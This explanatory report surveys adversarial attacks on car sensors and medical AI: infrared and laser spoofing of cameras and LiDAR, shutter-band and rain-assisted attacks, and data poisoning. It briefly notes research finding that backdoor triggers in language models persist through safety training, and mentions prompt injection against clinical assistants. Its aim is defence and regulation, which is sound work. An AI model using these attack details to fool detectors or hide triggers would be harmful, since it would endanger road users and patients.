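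In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on the same image sensor with and without a filter. The attack puts a spinning fan with infrared lights on its blades in front of a sign. People can see through the fan, but in dim light the camera's exposure lasts long enough to record the moving lights as a bright shape. Two classifiers misread every image taken without the filter and none of those taken with it.

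This protection should last, because knowing about the filter doesn't help an attacker get infrared light through it. But the attacker can switch to visible light. When the team put coloured lights on the fan, the blue, cyan and magenta discs caused a misreading every time, at all four distances from 5 to 20 metres. Passers-by could see these discs, so the filter makes the attack easier to notice but doesn't stop it.

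A filter also reduces what the camera can see at night, which is why some carmakers left it out. Both teams therefore propose software that detects the false colours infrared light produces. The detector from Kühr and colleagues raised two false alarms on about 27,000 clean images and caught between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the test. The detector from Sato and colleagues, which also checks for the fine speckle of laser light, caught 96% of attacked images by day and 92% at night, but wrongly flagged 5 of 75 clean images at night.

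These detectors depend heavily on the camera. Infrared light can look red, purple, magenta or orange depending on the sensor, so a carmaker that changes its camera has to measure the colours again. The colour also depends on the laser, which the attacker chooses. Neither team reports a test against an attacker who knew about the detector.

Choosing a different unfiltered camera probably wouldn't help. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) predicts that its attack on signs will work on other sensors, because they respond to near-infrared light in very similar ways. The results from the four cameras above support this.

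Sato and colleagues also tested PatchCleanser, a certified defence that works by covering parts of the image in turn. It certified the wrong label on 54% of attacked signs and 13% of clean ones. It assumed a patch slightly smaller than the one used in the attack, so its proof didn't strictly apply to the attacked signs. The errors on clean signs have a different cause. Covering part of the 3 on a 35 mph sign can make it look like an 85, whereas a dog is still recognisable with one corner covered.

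### Shutters and image processors

Most cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads an image row by row. A flashing light brightens only the rows the camera is exposing at that moment, which leaves bands across the picture. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) produced these bands on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried. They couldn't do it on an eighth camera, which had a global shutter that exposes every row at once. None of the eight was an automotive camera. However, the team also added recorded bands to driving videos, and these hid many of the objects that detectors had found.

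An attacker can still blind a global-shutter camera with a bright light, but blinding is much easier to notice than an attack that uses bands. In one comparison, a simple check for sudden changes between frames caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the band attacks, with no false alarms. The more expensive global shutter therefore pushes the attacker towards a cruder method that the car can detect.

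A chip called an image signal processor then turns the sensor's readings into a colour picture. It fills in missing colours and reduces noise, and each make does this differently. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) tested whether an attack designed for one processor also works on another, using two commercial chips and two simple programs, one that only fills in colours and one that also smooths the image. The team altered the sensor's raw data and used the same classifier throughout.

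| Attack designed for | Success on Movidius chip | Success on ARM chip | Success on colour and smoothing | Success on colour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius chip | 94% | 28% | 31% | 40% |
| ARM chip | 34% | 94% | 15% | 19% |
| Colour and smoothing | 30% | 19% | 97% | 94% |
| Colour only | 25% | 23% | 40% | 98% |

The real gap is probably wider than the table shows, because an attack counted as successful on the processor it was designed for only if it produced the label the attacker wanted, while any wrong label counted on the others. The exception is the 94% in the third row, where the two programs share their first step.

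A carmaker can't rely on this mismatch as a defence, since an attacker can buy the same camera. The mismatch can even help the attacker, because an investigator who photographed the scene with a different camera might find nothing wrong. When the team designed attacks to fool one processor but not the others, the attacks worked more than 90% of the time on the chosen processor and caused errors on the others at most 4.8% of the time. Altering raw data requires access to the inside of the camera, but the team got similar results with different lenses by showing altered images on a screen.

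### Newer LiDAR detectors have the same weaknesses

Recent LiDAR detectors find far more objects than older ones. In July 2026, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues examined whether they are also harder to fool, comparing two older detectors with two recent ones in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. The table shows how much accuracy each detector lost on the nuScenes driving dataset under four white-box attacks that edit the point cloud directly. The last column covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and gives the result of whichever attack worked best.

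| Detector | Accuracy score, no attack | Cars: points added | Cars: points shifted | Cars: points removed | Cars: features disrupted | People: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | 35.9 | 85% | 10% | 26% | 9% | 37% |
| CenterPoint (older) | 58.0 | 4% | 66% | 15% | 17% | 86% |
| PillarNeSt (recent) | 66.9 | 32% | 20% | 25% | 8% | 55% |
| FocalFormer3D (recent) | 70.5 | 8% | 39% | 21% | 18% | 82% |

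The paper's conclusion that recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors is roughly right. For cars, the recent detectors do better against the most damaging attack on each, losing 32% and 39%, compared with 85% and 66% for the older ones. For people outside cars, there is no clear improvement.

A detector's vulnerability seems to depend more on how it divides up space than on its age. PointPillars and PillarNeSt group points into tall columns, which blurs small shifts but lets a few added points distort a whole column. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use small boxes, which preserve detail, so small shifts affect them more.

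Objects were usually harder to hide when they were closer to the car or had more LiDAR points. The main exception was attacks that shifted points, which worked about as well within 20 metres as at 35 to 50 metres. When these attacks were used against CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D, the number of points also made little difference. The position of the points mattered less, although removing them from the middle of an object did more damage than removing them from its edges and corners. A LiDAR with more beams may therefore help against attacks that remove points, but not necessarily against those that shift them. Attacks also made detectors misjudge which way an object was facing, even when they still found it, and a planner uses that direction to predict where the object will go.

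These figures are a worst case, since a roadside laser can't move points precisely on a LiDAR with randomised timing. The only black-box attack in the study reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Other black-box attacks may reduce it more, and *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks transferred between LiDAR models.

### What rain does to attacks and defences

Weather changes a sensor's data even when the hardware stays the same. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, use this formula for the strength of a LiDAR echo in rain:

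P = (ρ/z²) × exp(−2aRᵇz)

Here ρ is how well the object reflects light, z is its distance in metres and R is the rainfall in millimetres an hour. The constants a = 0.01 and b = 0.6 come from LiDAR measurements. In heavy rain of 30 mm an hour, an echo from 20 metres away has about 5% of its dry-weather strength. Light from an attacker's laser passes through the rain only once, so over the same distance it would keep about 21% of its strength. But rain also makes it harder for the attacker to detect the LiDAR's pulses, and in the team's model it can cut the attacker's range to as little as six metres.

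Wet roads cause a bigger problem for defences. Water on the road reflects laser light away from the car, and in heavy rain more than 90% of the ground points beyond 12 metres disappeared. CARLO detects a phantom car by checking for pulses that pass through it, which works only if some of those pulses return from behind it. On a wet road, a phantom made of 20 points or fewer usually had no points behind it, so CARLO would treat it as real. ShadowCatcher checks for the empty shadow behind a solid object, and it accepted phantoms as real because a wet road has many empty patches.

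Capraru and colleagues argue that checks for sudden appearances, such as ADoPT, would also work less well in rain. At 13 metres, an object returned about 100 points in moderate rain and 50 in very heavy rain, so a real car can seem to appear or vanish as the rain changes. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses with existing methods by waiting for rain.

The evidence that rain makes the detector itself easier to fool is weaker. In simulation, 20 false points were always enough to create a phantom car 10 to 15 metres away, in both dry weather and heavy rain. At 20 to 24 metres, heavy rain reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% on a 16-beam LiDAR, but the rate stayed at 100% on a 64-beam one. The success rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests only about five scenes per result. Even without an attack, the 16-beam sensor found a real car at that distance only 20% of the time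 in heavy rain, so a car using it should slow down anyway.

### Does a defence survive a change of scanner?

Medical images also depend on the device. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs an image from the measurements. Filtered back projection does this in one pass, while iterative reconstruction adjusts the image repeatedly until it fits the measurements and usually leaves less noise. Images of pathology slides vary because laboratories stain tissue and scanners record colours differently.

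Most attacks on medical images add faint patterns, so small differences in texture or colour can affect the attack as well as the defence. The universal pattern that fooled pathology models was much less effective on images from another collection, perhaps partly because of differences between laboratories.

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (June 2026), Balli, Stendardo and colleagues tested adversarial training on a model that examines CT scans of a plastic test object and estimates how clearly a person could see small cylinders inside it. The model doesn't diagnose patients, but its estimates help hospitals choose the lowest usable radiation dose.

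Adversarial training cut the success rate of a white-box attack on the model's visibility rating from 52% to 7%. When training also covered attacks on the cylinder's estimated position, the rate was 13%. Neither version was noticeably worse at its normal task, whereas the hardened tissue and retinal models were. A plastic cylinder is a much simpler target than a tumour, which may explain the difference.

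The 7% figure may make the hardened model look safer than it is. The attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and such attacks usually succeed nearly every time against an undefended model. Here it succeeded against the undefended model only about half the time, while a simpler one-step attack reached 75%. A better version of the attack might also cause more errors in the hardened model.

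Balli and colleagues say that adversarial training may help a model work on images from other scanners and protocols, but they didn't test this. All their images came from one Siemens scanner. They included different reconstruction methods and eight radiation doses but mixed them, so the results don't show whether protection learned with one setting carries over to another.

To find out, a hospital would have to attack the ordinary and hardened models again using images from the new scanner. On the original scanner, training reduced attack success by 45 points. Suppose that on the new one, attacks succeed 60% of the time against the ordinary model and 30% against the hardened one. Then

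durability = (60 − 30) ÷ (52 − 7) = 67%

The hospital would also need to check accuracy on clean images, because a model that gives every scan the same answer is hard to attack but useless. On the road, AdROD's protection was weaker in a test with a wider lens, although other conditions differed too.

### Fitting a model onto a small chip

A model often has to be shrunk to run in a car or a portable medical device. Quantisation stores its numbers less precisely, often with 8 bits instead of 32, and pruning removes connections that contribute little. Both change the model's calculations and so may change its robustness.

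Suppose a quantised model rounds an internal value to the nearest 0.1. An attack that raises the value from 0.41 to 0.44 has no effect, because both round to 0.4. But raising it from 0.44 to 0.46 changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, so a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.1. Rounding removes many small changes and enlarges a few, and an attacker can search for the ones it enlarges.

Rounding can also hide the gradient, but an attacker can overcome this as with image compression. An attack designed on the full-precision model may also work, since the two models give nearly the same answers. A developer should therefore try both methods on the version that will run on the chip. The developer also needs to recalculate any certificate from randomised smoothing, because the vote shares that set its radius have to come from the compressed model.

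Comparisons between fast and slow detectors don't show whether smaller models are weaker, because the detectors differ in more than size. In one of the simulations by Köhler and colleagues, the bands hid 82% of objects from a detector that takes 30 milliseconds per image, and 51% from one that takes 89 milliseconds. In the infrared laser tests on stop signs, the slower type of detector did worse. The laser fooled it at all four distances, but fooled one of the faster detectors at only one of them.

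The chip also limits which defences a car can use, as the low frame rate of AdROD's ten detectors showed.

### One design or several?

If every robotaxi in a fleet has the same hardware and software, a single flaw can affect the whole fleet, but the operator can also test one fix and use it to protect every vehicle. Using several designs limits how many vehicles an attack affects, if an attack on one design doesn't work on the others.

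Attacks designed on one model vary widely in how well they work on others. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested attacks on four research models that plan a car's path. An attack designed on one model almost never worked on a model from a different family, but sometimes worked within the same family. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches designed on two detectors also substantially impaired others. The infrared disc from Kühr and colleagues, placed on a stop sign, fooled most of ten other models at 15 or 20 metres, but very few at 5 metres.

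Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw in any one design within a year. A fleet with a single design has a 10% chance of being completely exposed. If the company splits the fleet equally among four designs with unrelated flaws, the chance that all four are exposed falls to 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But the chance that at least one is exposed rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and each car's risk is still 10%.

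If a flaw in one design also has a 20% chance of working on each of the others, each car's risk rises to

1 − 0.9 × 0.98³ = 15%

This assumes that attackers study each of the four designs as thoroughly as they would study one. If they have to divide their time, the risk is lower. Either way, the main benefit of a mixed fleet is that a city is unlikely to lose all its robotaxis at once. A mixed fleet gives much less protection to a passenger whose attacker knows which design they are riding in. The company also has to test each defence and update on every design, so some cars may wait longer for a fix.

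Mixing designs helps only if they differ in the part that the attack exploits. Four makes of car with four different detectors could all misread the same sign if none of their cameras has an infrared filter. A carmaker could put a filtered and an unfiltered camera in the same car. An infrared pattern on a sign would then appear only in the unfiltered camera's image, and the mismatch would reveal the attack. Road signs reflect headlights back towards the car, so the filtered camera should still be able to read them at night, while the unfiltered one is used to detect pedestrians. This would add the cost of a second camera, and it wouldn't stop an attack that uses visible light.

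## How are defences kept effective after deployment, and who requires it?

When an attacker gets round a defence, cars and hospitals stay exposed until someone notices, builds a fix, obtains approval and installs it:

exposure time = time to notice + time to build + time to approve + time to install

Noticing an attack is probably the longest stage, at least in hospitals. Abtahi (2026) estimates in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that a hospital would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect harmful examples planted in a model's training data. This is an expert judgement about hypothetical attacks, and an altered scan could take more or less time to notice. The table uses an assumed nine months for this stage and invented figures for the others.

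| Stage | Days | Total exposure if this stage took half as long |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | 270 | 245 days |
| Build a fix | 20 | 370 days |
| Obtain approval | 60 | 350 days |
| Install it everywhere | 30 | 365 days |
| Total | 380 | |

Building the fix twice as fast would shorten the exposure by less than 3%, and an attacker needs nobody's approval. AI agents therefore help attackers more by designing attacks than they help defenders by writing fixes. The grace period that Dai and colleagues defined would exclude the first 270 days.

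### Old sensors stay on the road

A carmaker can send new software to most of its cars within weeks, but a LiDAR that accepts false pulses stays on the car. Suppose the factory switches to a better sensor, and owners scrap 8% of the remaining old cars each year. The share still in use after t years is

0.92ᵗ

Of the cars with the old sensor, 51% are still on the road after eight years and 19% after twenty. On average, these cars stay on the road for another 12 years. If a software fix took six months from start to finish, the hardware exposure would last about 24 times as long as the software exposure.

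The 12 years begin only when the factory stops fitting the old sensor, and designing a replacement may add several years. Owners scrap few nearly new cars, so a recent model would last longer than 12 years. A robotaxi company can replace sensors more easily because it has its own depots. Carmakers could recall their cars, but fitting a new LiDAR to each one would be expensive.

### The upkeep cycle

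Between discoveries, the developer and the operator have to keep checking that the defence still works:

1. The car or hospital logs suspect inputs, such as frames in which the sensors disagree or scans on which a radiologist overruled the software.
2. After every update, the developer repeats all the attacks it knows about and checks accuracy on clean data.
3. Testers look for new attacks, both published ones and their own.
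4. If an attack works, the operator restricts what the system may do until a fix is ready.

The log has to contain raw sensor data and the software version. Engineers can't reconstruct a false laser pulse from a list of detected objects, and they can't reproduce a failure without knowing which version produced it.

Repeating an old attack on an updated model requires running the attack's search again, because images saved from the original attack were designed for the old model and measure only how well the attack transfers to the new one. Suppose the saved images fool the current model 90% of the time and the updated one 30% of the time. If the developer runs the search again on the updated model, the attack might succeed 85% of the time. The update would then have reduced the attack's success rate by 5 percentage points rather than 60.

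Small tests can also miss a decline in a defence's effectiveness. If attack success rises from 10% to 15%, testing 100 attempts before and 100 after isn't enough to reliably distinguish the rise from chance, but 1,000 of each usually is. Running that many attempts is easy with image files but impractical with printed signs and a moving car, so a developer can run physical tests only on a few important cases.

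### How an update can undo earlier protection

Retraining a model changes the weights that made it robust. When a hospital retrains its model on scans from new patients, ordinary training optimises for accuracy on those scans and does nothing to preserve resistance to attack. Dai and colleagues found that even training against a new attack can weaken protection against older ones.

An update can also break a defence that sits outside the model. For example, a detector may compare the features the model extracts from an image with those of normal images. A new model produces different features, so someone has to reset the detector's threshold. Changing the camera or chip can have the same effect. A hospital that rents a language model may not control when the model changes, because the supplier can replace it.

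Some weaknesses survive updates that should remove them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* cites research by Anthropic in which hidden triggers in a language model persisted through further training, including adversarial training. If a hospital downloads a compromised model, the trigger may therefore remain even after the hospital trains the model to be safer. The paper recommends checking where a model came from and what others have changed before using it.

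### Attack, fault or new patients?

Dirt on a lens and glare from a wet road can make a car's sensors disagree as much as an attack can. In a hospital, a decision-support system's accuracy may fall because the patients are older, the scanner is new or doctors have changed how they record a diagnosis.

An attack on a small group of patients is especially hard to find. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers, and an attack cuts this to 40% for a group that makes up 2% of patients. The overall rate falls to

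0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 40% = 89%

In a hospital with 500 cancer cases a year, chance alone often moves the overall rate by more than one percentage point. Within the group, the model would miss about six in ten cancers instead of one in ten, but someone would have to examine that group separately to notice. Even then, as Abtahi points out, the pattern could look like the unequal care that some groups already receive. Privacy law can also slow the search, because hospitals often avoid large-scale comparisons of identifiable records for fear of breaking the law.

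Abtahi proposes running several different models, including earlier versions, on the same cases and watching for changes in how often they disagree. If the current models agree with each other but differ from the older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one supplier's model starts to differ from the rest, someone should investigate it. Nobody has tested the proposal in a hospital, and its running costs and false-alarm rate are unknown. It would also miss an attack that fools all the models in the same way, as the universal pattern for pathology images partly did.

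### Restricting the system until a fix arrives

In the example above, a hospital that sent doubtful scans straight to a radiologist from day 270 would reduce its risk for the last 110 days. A robotaxi company could slow its cars or keep them away from the street where the attack happened.

For clinical assistants, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends starting with narrow tasks and checking that each action is within the assistant's permissions. For example, an assistant could draft discharge instructions and prepare medication changes, but a clinician would have to approve them before they took effect. Since doctors often accept a hostile assistant's advice, a hospital that suspects an attack might do better to stop the assistant from preparing medication changes.

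Attackers can exploit a restricted mode as well. For example, a hospital's software might read 500 scans a day, and its radiologists might have time to review 50 extra. False alarms on 3% of scans would take up 15 of those reviews. An attacker who triggered alarms on 40 more scans with crude marks would raise the total to 55, more than the radiologists could handle. The hospital needs to decide beforehand which flagged scans to review first, or its staff may switch the alarm off.

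### Can AI agents do the testing?

Many hospitals have no one who can attack a model to test its security. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this for them.

Each agent received a trained model, patient data and a written procedure for the audit. It had to write its own code and submit a report within 40 commands. There were six tasks, combining two datasets (breast tumour measurements and deaths in intensive care) with three models: an undefended one, one with adjusted probabilities and one with adversarial training. The agents measured four things and combined them into a score out of 100:

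score = 35 × (resistance to small changes) + 25 × (privacy of training records) + 20 × (accuracy of stated probabilities) + 20 × (distance from a changed answer)

The correct scores ranged from 55.6 to 90.4. An agent earned full marks if its total was within 5 points of the correct one and each of the four parts, measured from 0 to 1, was within 0.1.

| Agent | Runs with full marks | Cost of 18 runs |
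|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

Five of GPT-4o's seven failures were runs that ended without a report. In another it submitted an empty file, and in the last it combined four acceptable measurements into a total of 34.8 instead of 56.8. A simple check on the report would catch most of these errors.

All three models are now old, so current agents should find the test easy. The instructions outlined every attack, so the test measured whether agents could carry out these attacks, not whether they could find other weaknesses. The clinical models were also much simpler than the neural networks that read scans. Carrying out known attacks may be enough for routine repeat testing, and each run cost less than a dollar for the two successful agents, so a developer could afford one after every update.

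### What the rules require

No major rule for cars or clinical software requires developers to test their products against attackers who know about the defence. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Adversarial testing | Repeated testing |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (vehicle cybersecurity) | Tests of security measures before approval, with no set attacks | Yearly confirmation that measures still work |
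| UN Regulation 156 (vehicle software updates) | None | A process for assessing each update |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI safety in vehicles) | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Section 524B (US medical devices) | No set attacks | Monitoring and patches |
| US FDA cybersecurity guidance | Security testing recommended | Recommended at regular intervals |
| US pre-approved change plans | Only if the plan includes it | Tests for each planned change |
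| EU AI Act, Article 15 (not yet in application) | Protection required, with no set test | Consistent performance required, with no schedule |

#### Vehicles

The most detailed duties are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which applies in the EU, Japan and many other countries. A carmaker must test its security measures before approval, and the approval authority tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the documented measures. After approval, the carmaker must monitor its vehicles continually and deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe". At least once a year, it must also confirm to the authority that its protections still work. The regulation doesn't set a deadline in days for fixes or specify what evidence the yearly confirmation needs.

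It is also unclear how far the regulation covers adversarial inputs. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a road sign doesn't touch the car. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors, such as a magnet disturbing a gearbox sensor, but altered signs and false laser pulses aren't listed. Carmakers must also consider other relevant risks, so an authority could require tests with signs and lasers, but it doesn't have to.

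Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency. A LiDAR maker therefore has duties only if a carmaker passes them on, usually by contract. The carmaker's security process, including for old sensors, has to continue until no vehicle of that type is left on the road. This may be hard to enforce, because the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and which authority they concern, are the subject of a request for guidance listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

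UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to have a certified process for software updates. The carmaker must check whether an update affects any approved system, protect it from tampering and make sure that a failed installation leaves the vehicle safe. The protection against tampering stops an attacker from sending a false update, but it doesn't show whether a genuine one has made the vehicle's sign detector easier to fool. Under Regulation 155, the carmaker must report changes that affect cybersecurity, and the approval authority may then ask for another test.

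ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives carmakers a method for showing that errors in a vehicle's AI won't cause unacceptable harm, and it covers monitoring after sale. It is voluntary, with no legal force of its own. The United States hasn't joined the agreement behind the UN regulations, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, so neither regulation applies to robotaxis in American cities.

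#### Medical software in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new device applications since March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Manufacturers must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, release patches regularly (and faster for critical flaws) and list the software components they use. Devices already on sale are generally exempt until a change requires a new application.

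The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further in its non-binding guidance. It recommends trying to break into the device before sale and testing it again at regular intervals afterwards, such as every year. Its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI lists altered inputs and poisoned training data among the threats to consider.

Manufacturers can shorten the approval stage with a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could allow retraining against newly discovered attacks, provided that accuracy on clean scans falls by no more than one percentage point and no older attack becomes more successful. In the earlier example, this would save up to 60 days. But plans are optional,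 and the FDA doesn't require them to cover attacks.

Some clinical software falls outside these rules. Under a 2016 law, software isn't a medical device if it gives recommendations to health professionals, doesn't analyse images or signals, and lets the professionals independently review the reasons for those recommendations. A program that reads CT scans is therefore a device, but an assistant that reads notes and suggests a drug to a doctor may not be. The exemption covers some of the software most exposed to prompt injection. General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside the rules too, because their makers don't sell them for diagnosis or treatment.

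#### Medical software in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only binding rule covered here that mentions adversarial inputs. It requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to resist attempts to alter their outputs, with measures "where appropriate" against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most powerful general-purpose models. That testing is meant to find large-scale risks to society, which wouldn't necessarily include a bad drug recommendation.

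Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Low-risk devices that manufacturers assess themselves are generally outside the high-risk rules, as is software with no medical purpose. Cars have separate approval rules, so Article 15 won't apply to them directly.

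Products already on sale are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells the first unit of a diagnostic system in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units in 2030 without meeting Article 15. The exemption could discourage improvements, because replacing a fragile model with a hardened one might count as a significant change and make all the rules apply. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

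Medical devices may never come fully under Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Commission has proposed a revision of device law that would exempt them from the Act's high-risk requirements, though it could add some back later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The European Parliament's public health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that the Parliament would vote in December. The Parliament and national governments still have to agree on a final text.

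### Should the law require adversarial tests?

Abtahi proposes mandatory adversarial testing of medical AI before sale and throughout use, along with monitoring for signs of poisoning and a system for reporting suspected attacks. Abtahi finds that FDA guidance concentrates on gradual declines in performance, and that the EU's AI and device laws don't specifically require testing medical AI against attackers. Laboratory studies suggest that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can plant a hidden trigger in a model, however large its training set. In a set of a million images, 250 poisoned ones would make up 0.025%. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss such a trigger.

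Ordinary accuracy tests miss weaknesses to both altered inputs and poisoned data. Most of the poisoning experiments used general benchmarks, so results for real hospital systems could differ. A mandatory test might also miss a hidden trigger, because the tester would have to guess the trigger or have a good way of searching for it. Small changes to an image are easier to test because the tester can look for them directly.

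The main danger is that regulators would choose a fixed list of attacks and developers would learn to pass it. Eniolade's audit shows how this could happen. It scored the hardened tumour model with the same kind of simple attack the model had trained on. The model received a perfect mark for resistance to small changes and 90.4 overall, which rates as ready for use. Eniolade acknowledges that the attack may also have missed the model's real weaknesses, because it was computed from a simpler substitute model. If a better attack lowered the model's AUC by 0.30, its overall score would fall below 80 and it would lose that rating.

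A single overall score can hide a serious failure. Small changes to the inputs made the undefended tumour model rank almost all patients in the wrong order, but it still scored 57 out of 100 because it did well on the other three measurements.

A compulsory pass mark could also harm patients. Adversarial training made the bowel tissue model less accurate on clean images, which is a bad trade-off where attacks are rare. A rule that only required developers to test their models and publish the results would let hospitals choose the more accurate model when the risk of attack is low.

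The law could specify a testing procedure instead of a fixed list of attacks. Independent testers would receive the model, a description of its defences and a set budget for designing new attacks, and would repeat the testing after each major update. Results would depend on the testers' skill, which would make products harder to compare and give companies a reason to look for a lenient tester. Regulators could reduce both problems by choosing the testers themselves and requiring every test to include a small set of standard attacks.

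Under UN Regulation 155, vehicle approval authorities already upload their assessment methods and minimum performance levels to a secure shared database, where other authorities can comment on them. The authorities could also use the database to share new attacks, so that a carmaker couldn't avoid a difficult test by applying in another country.
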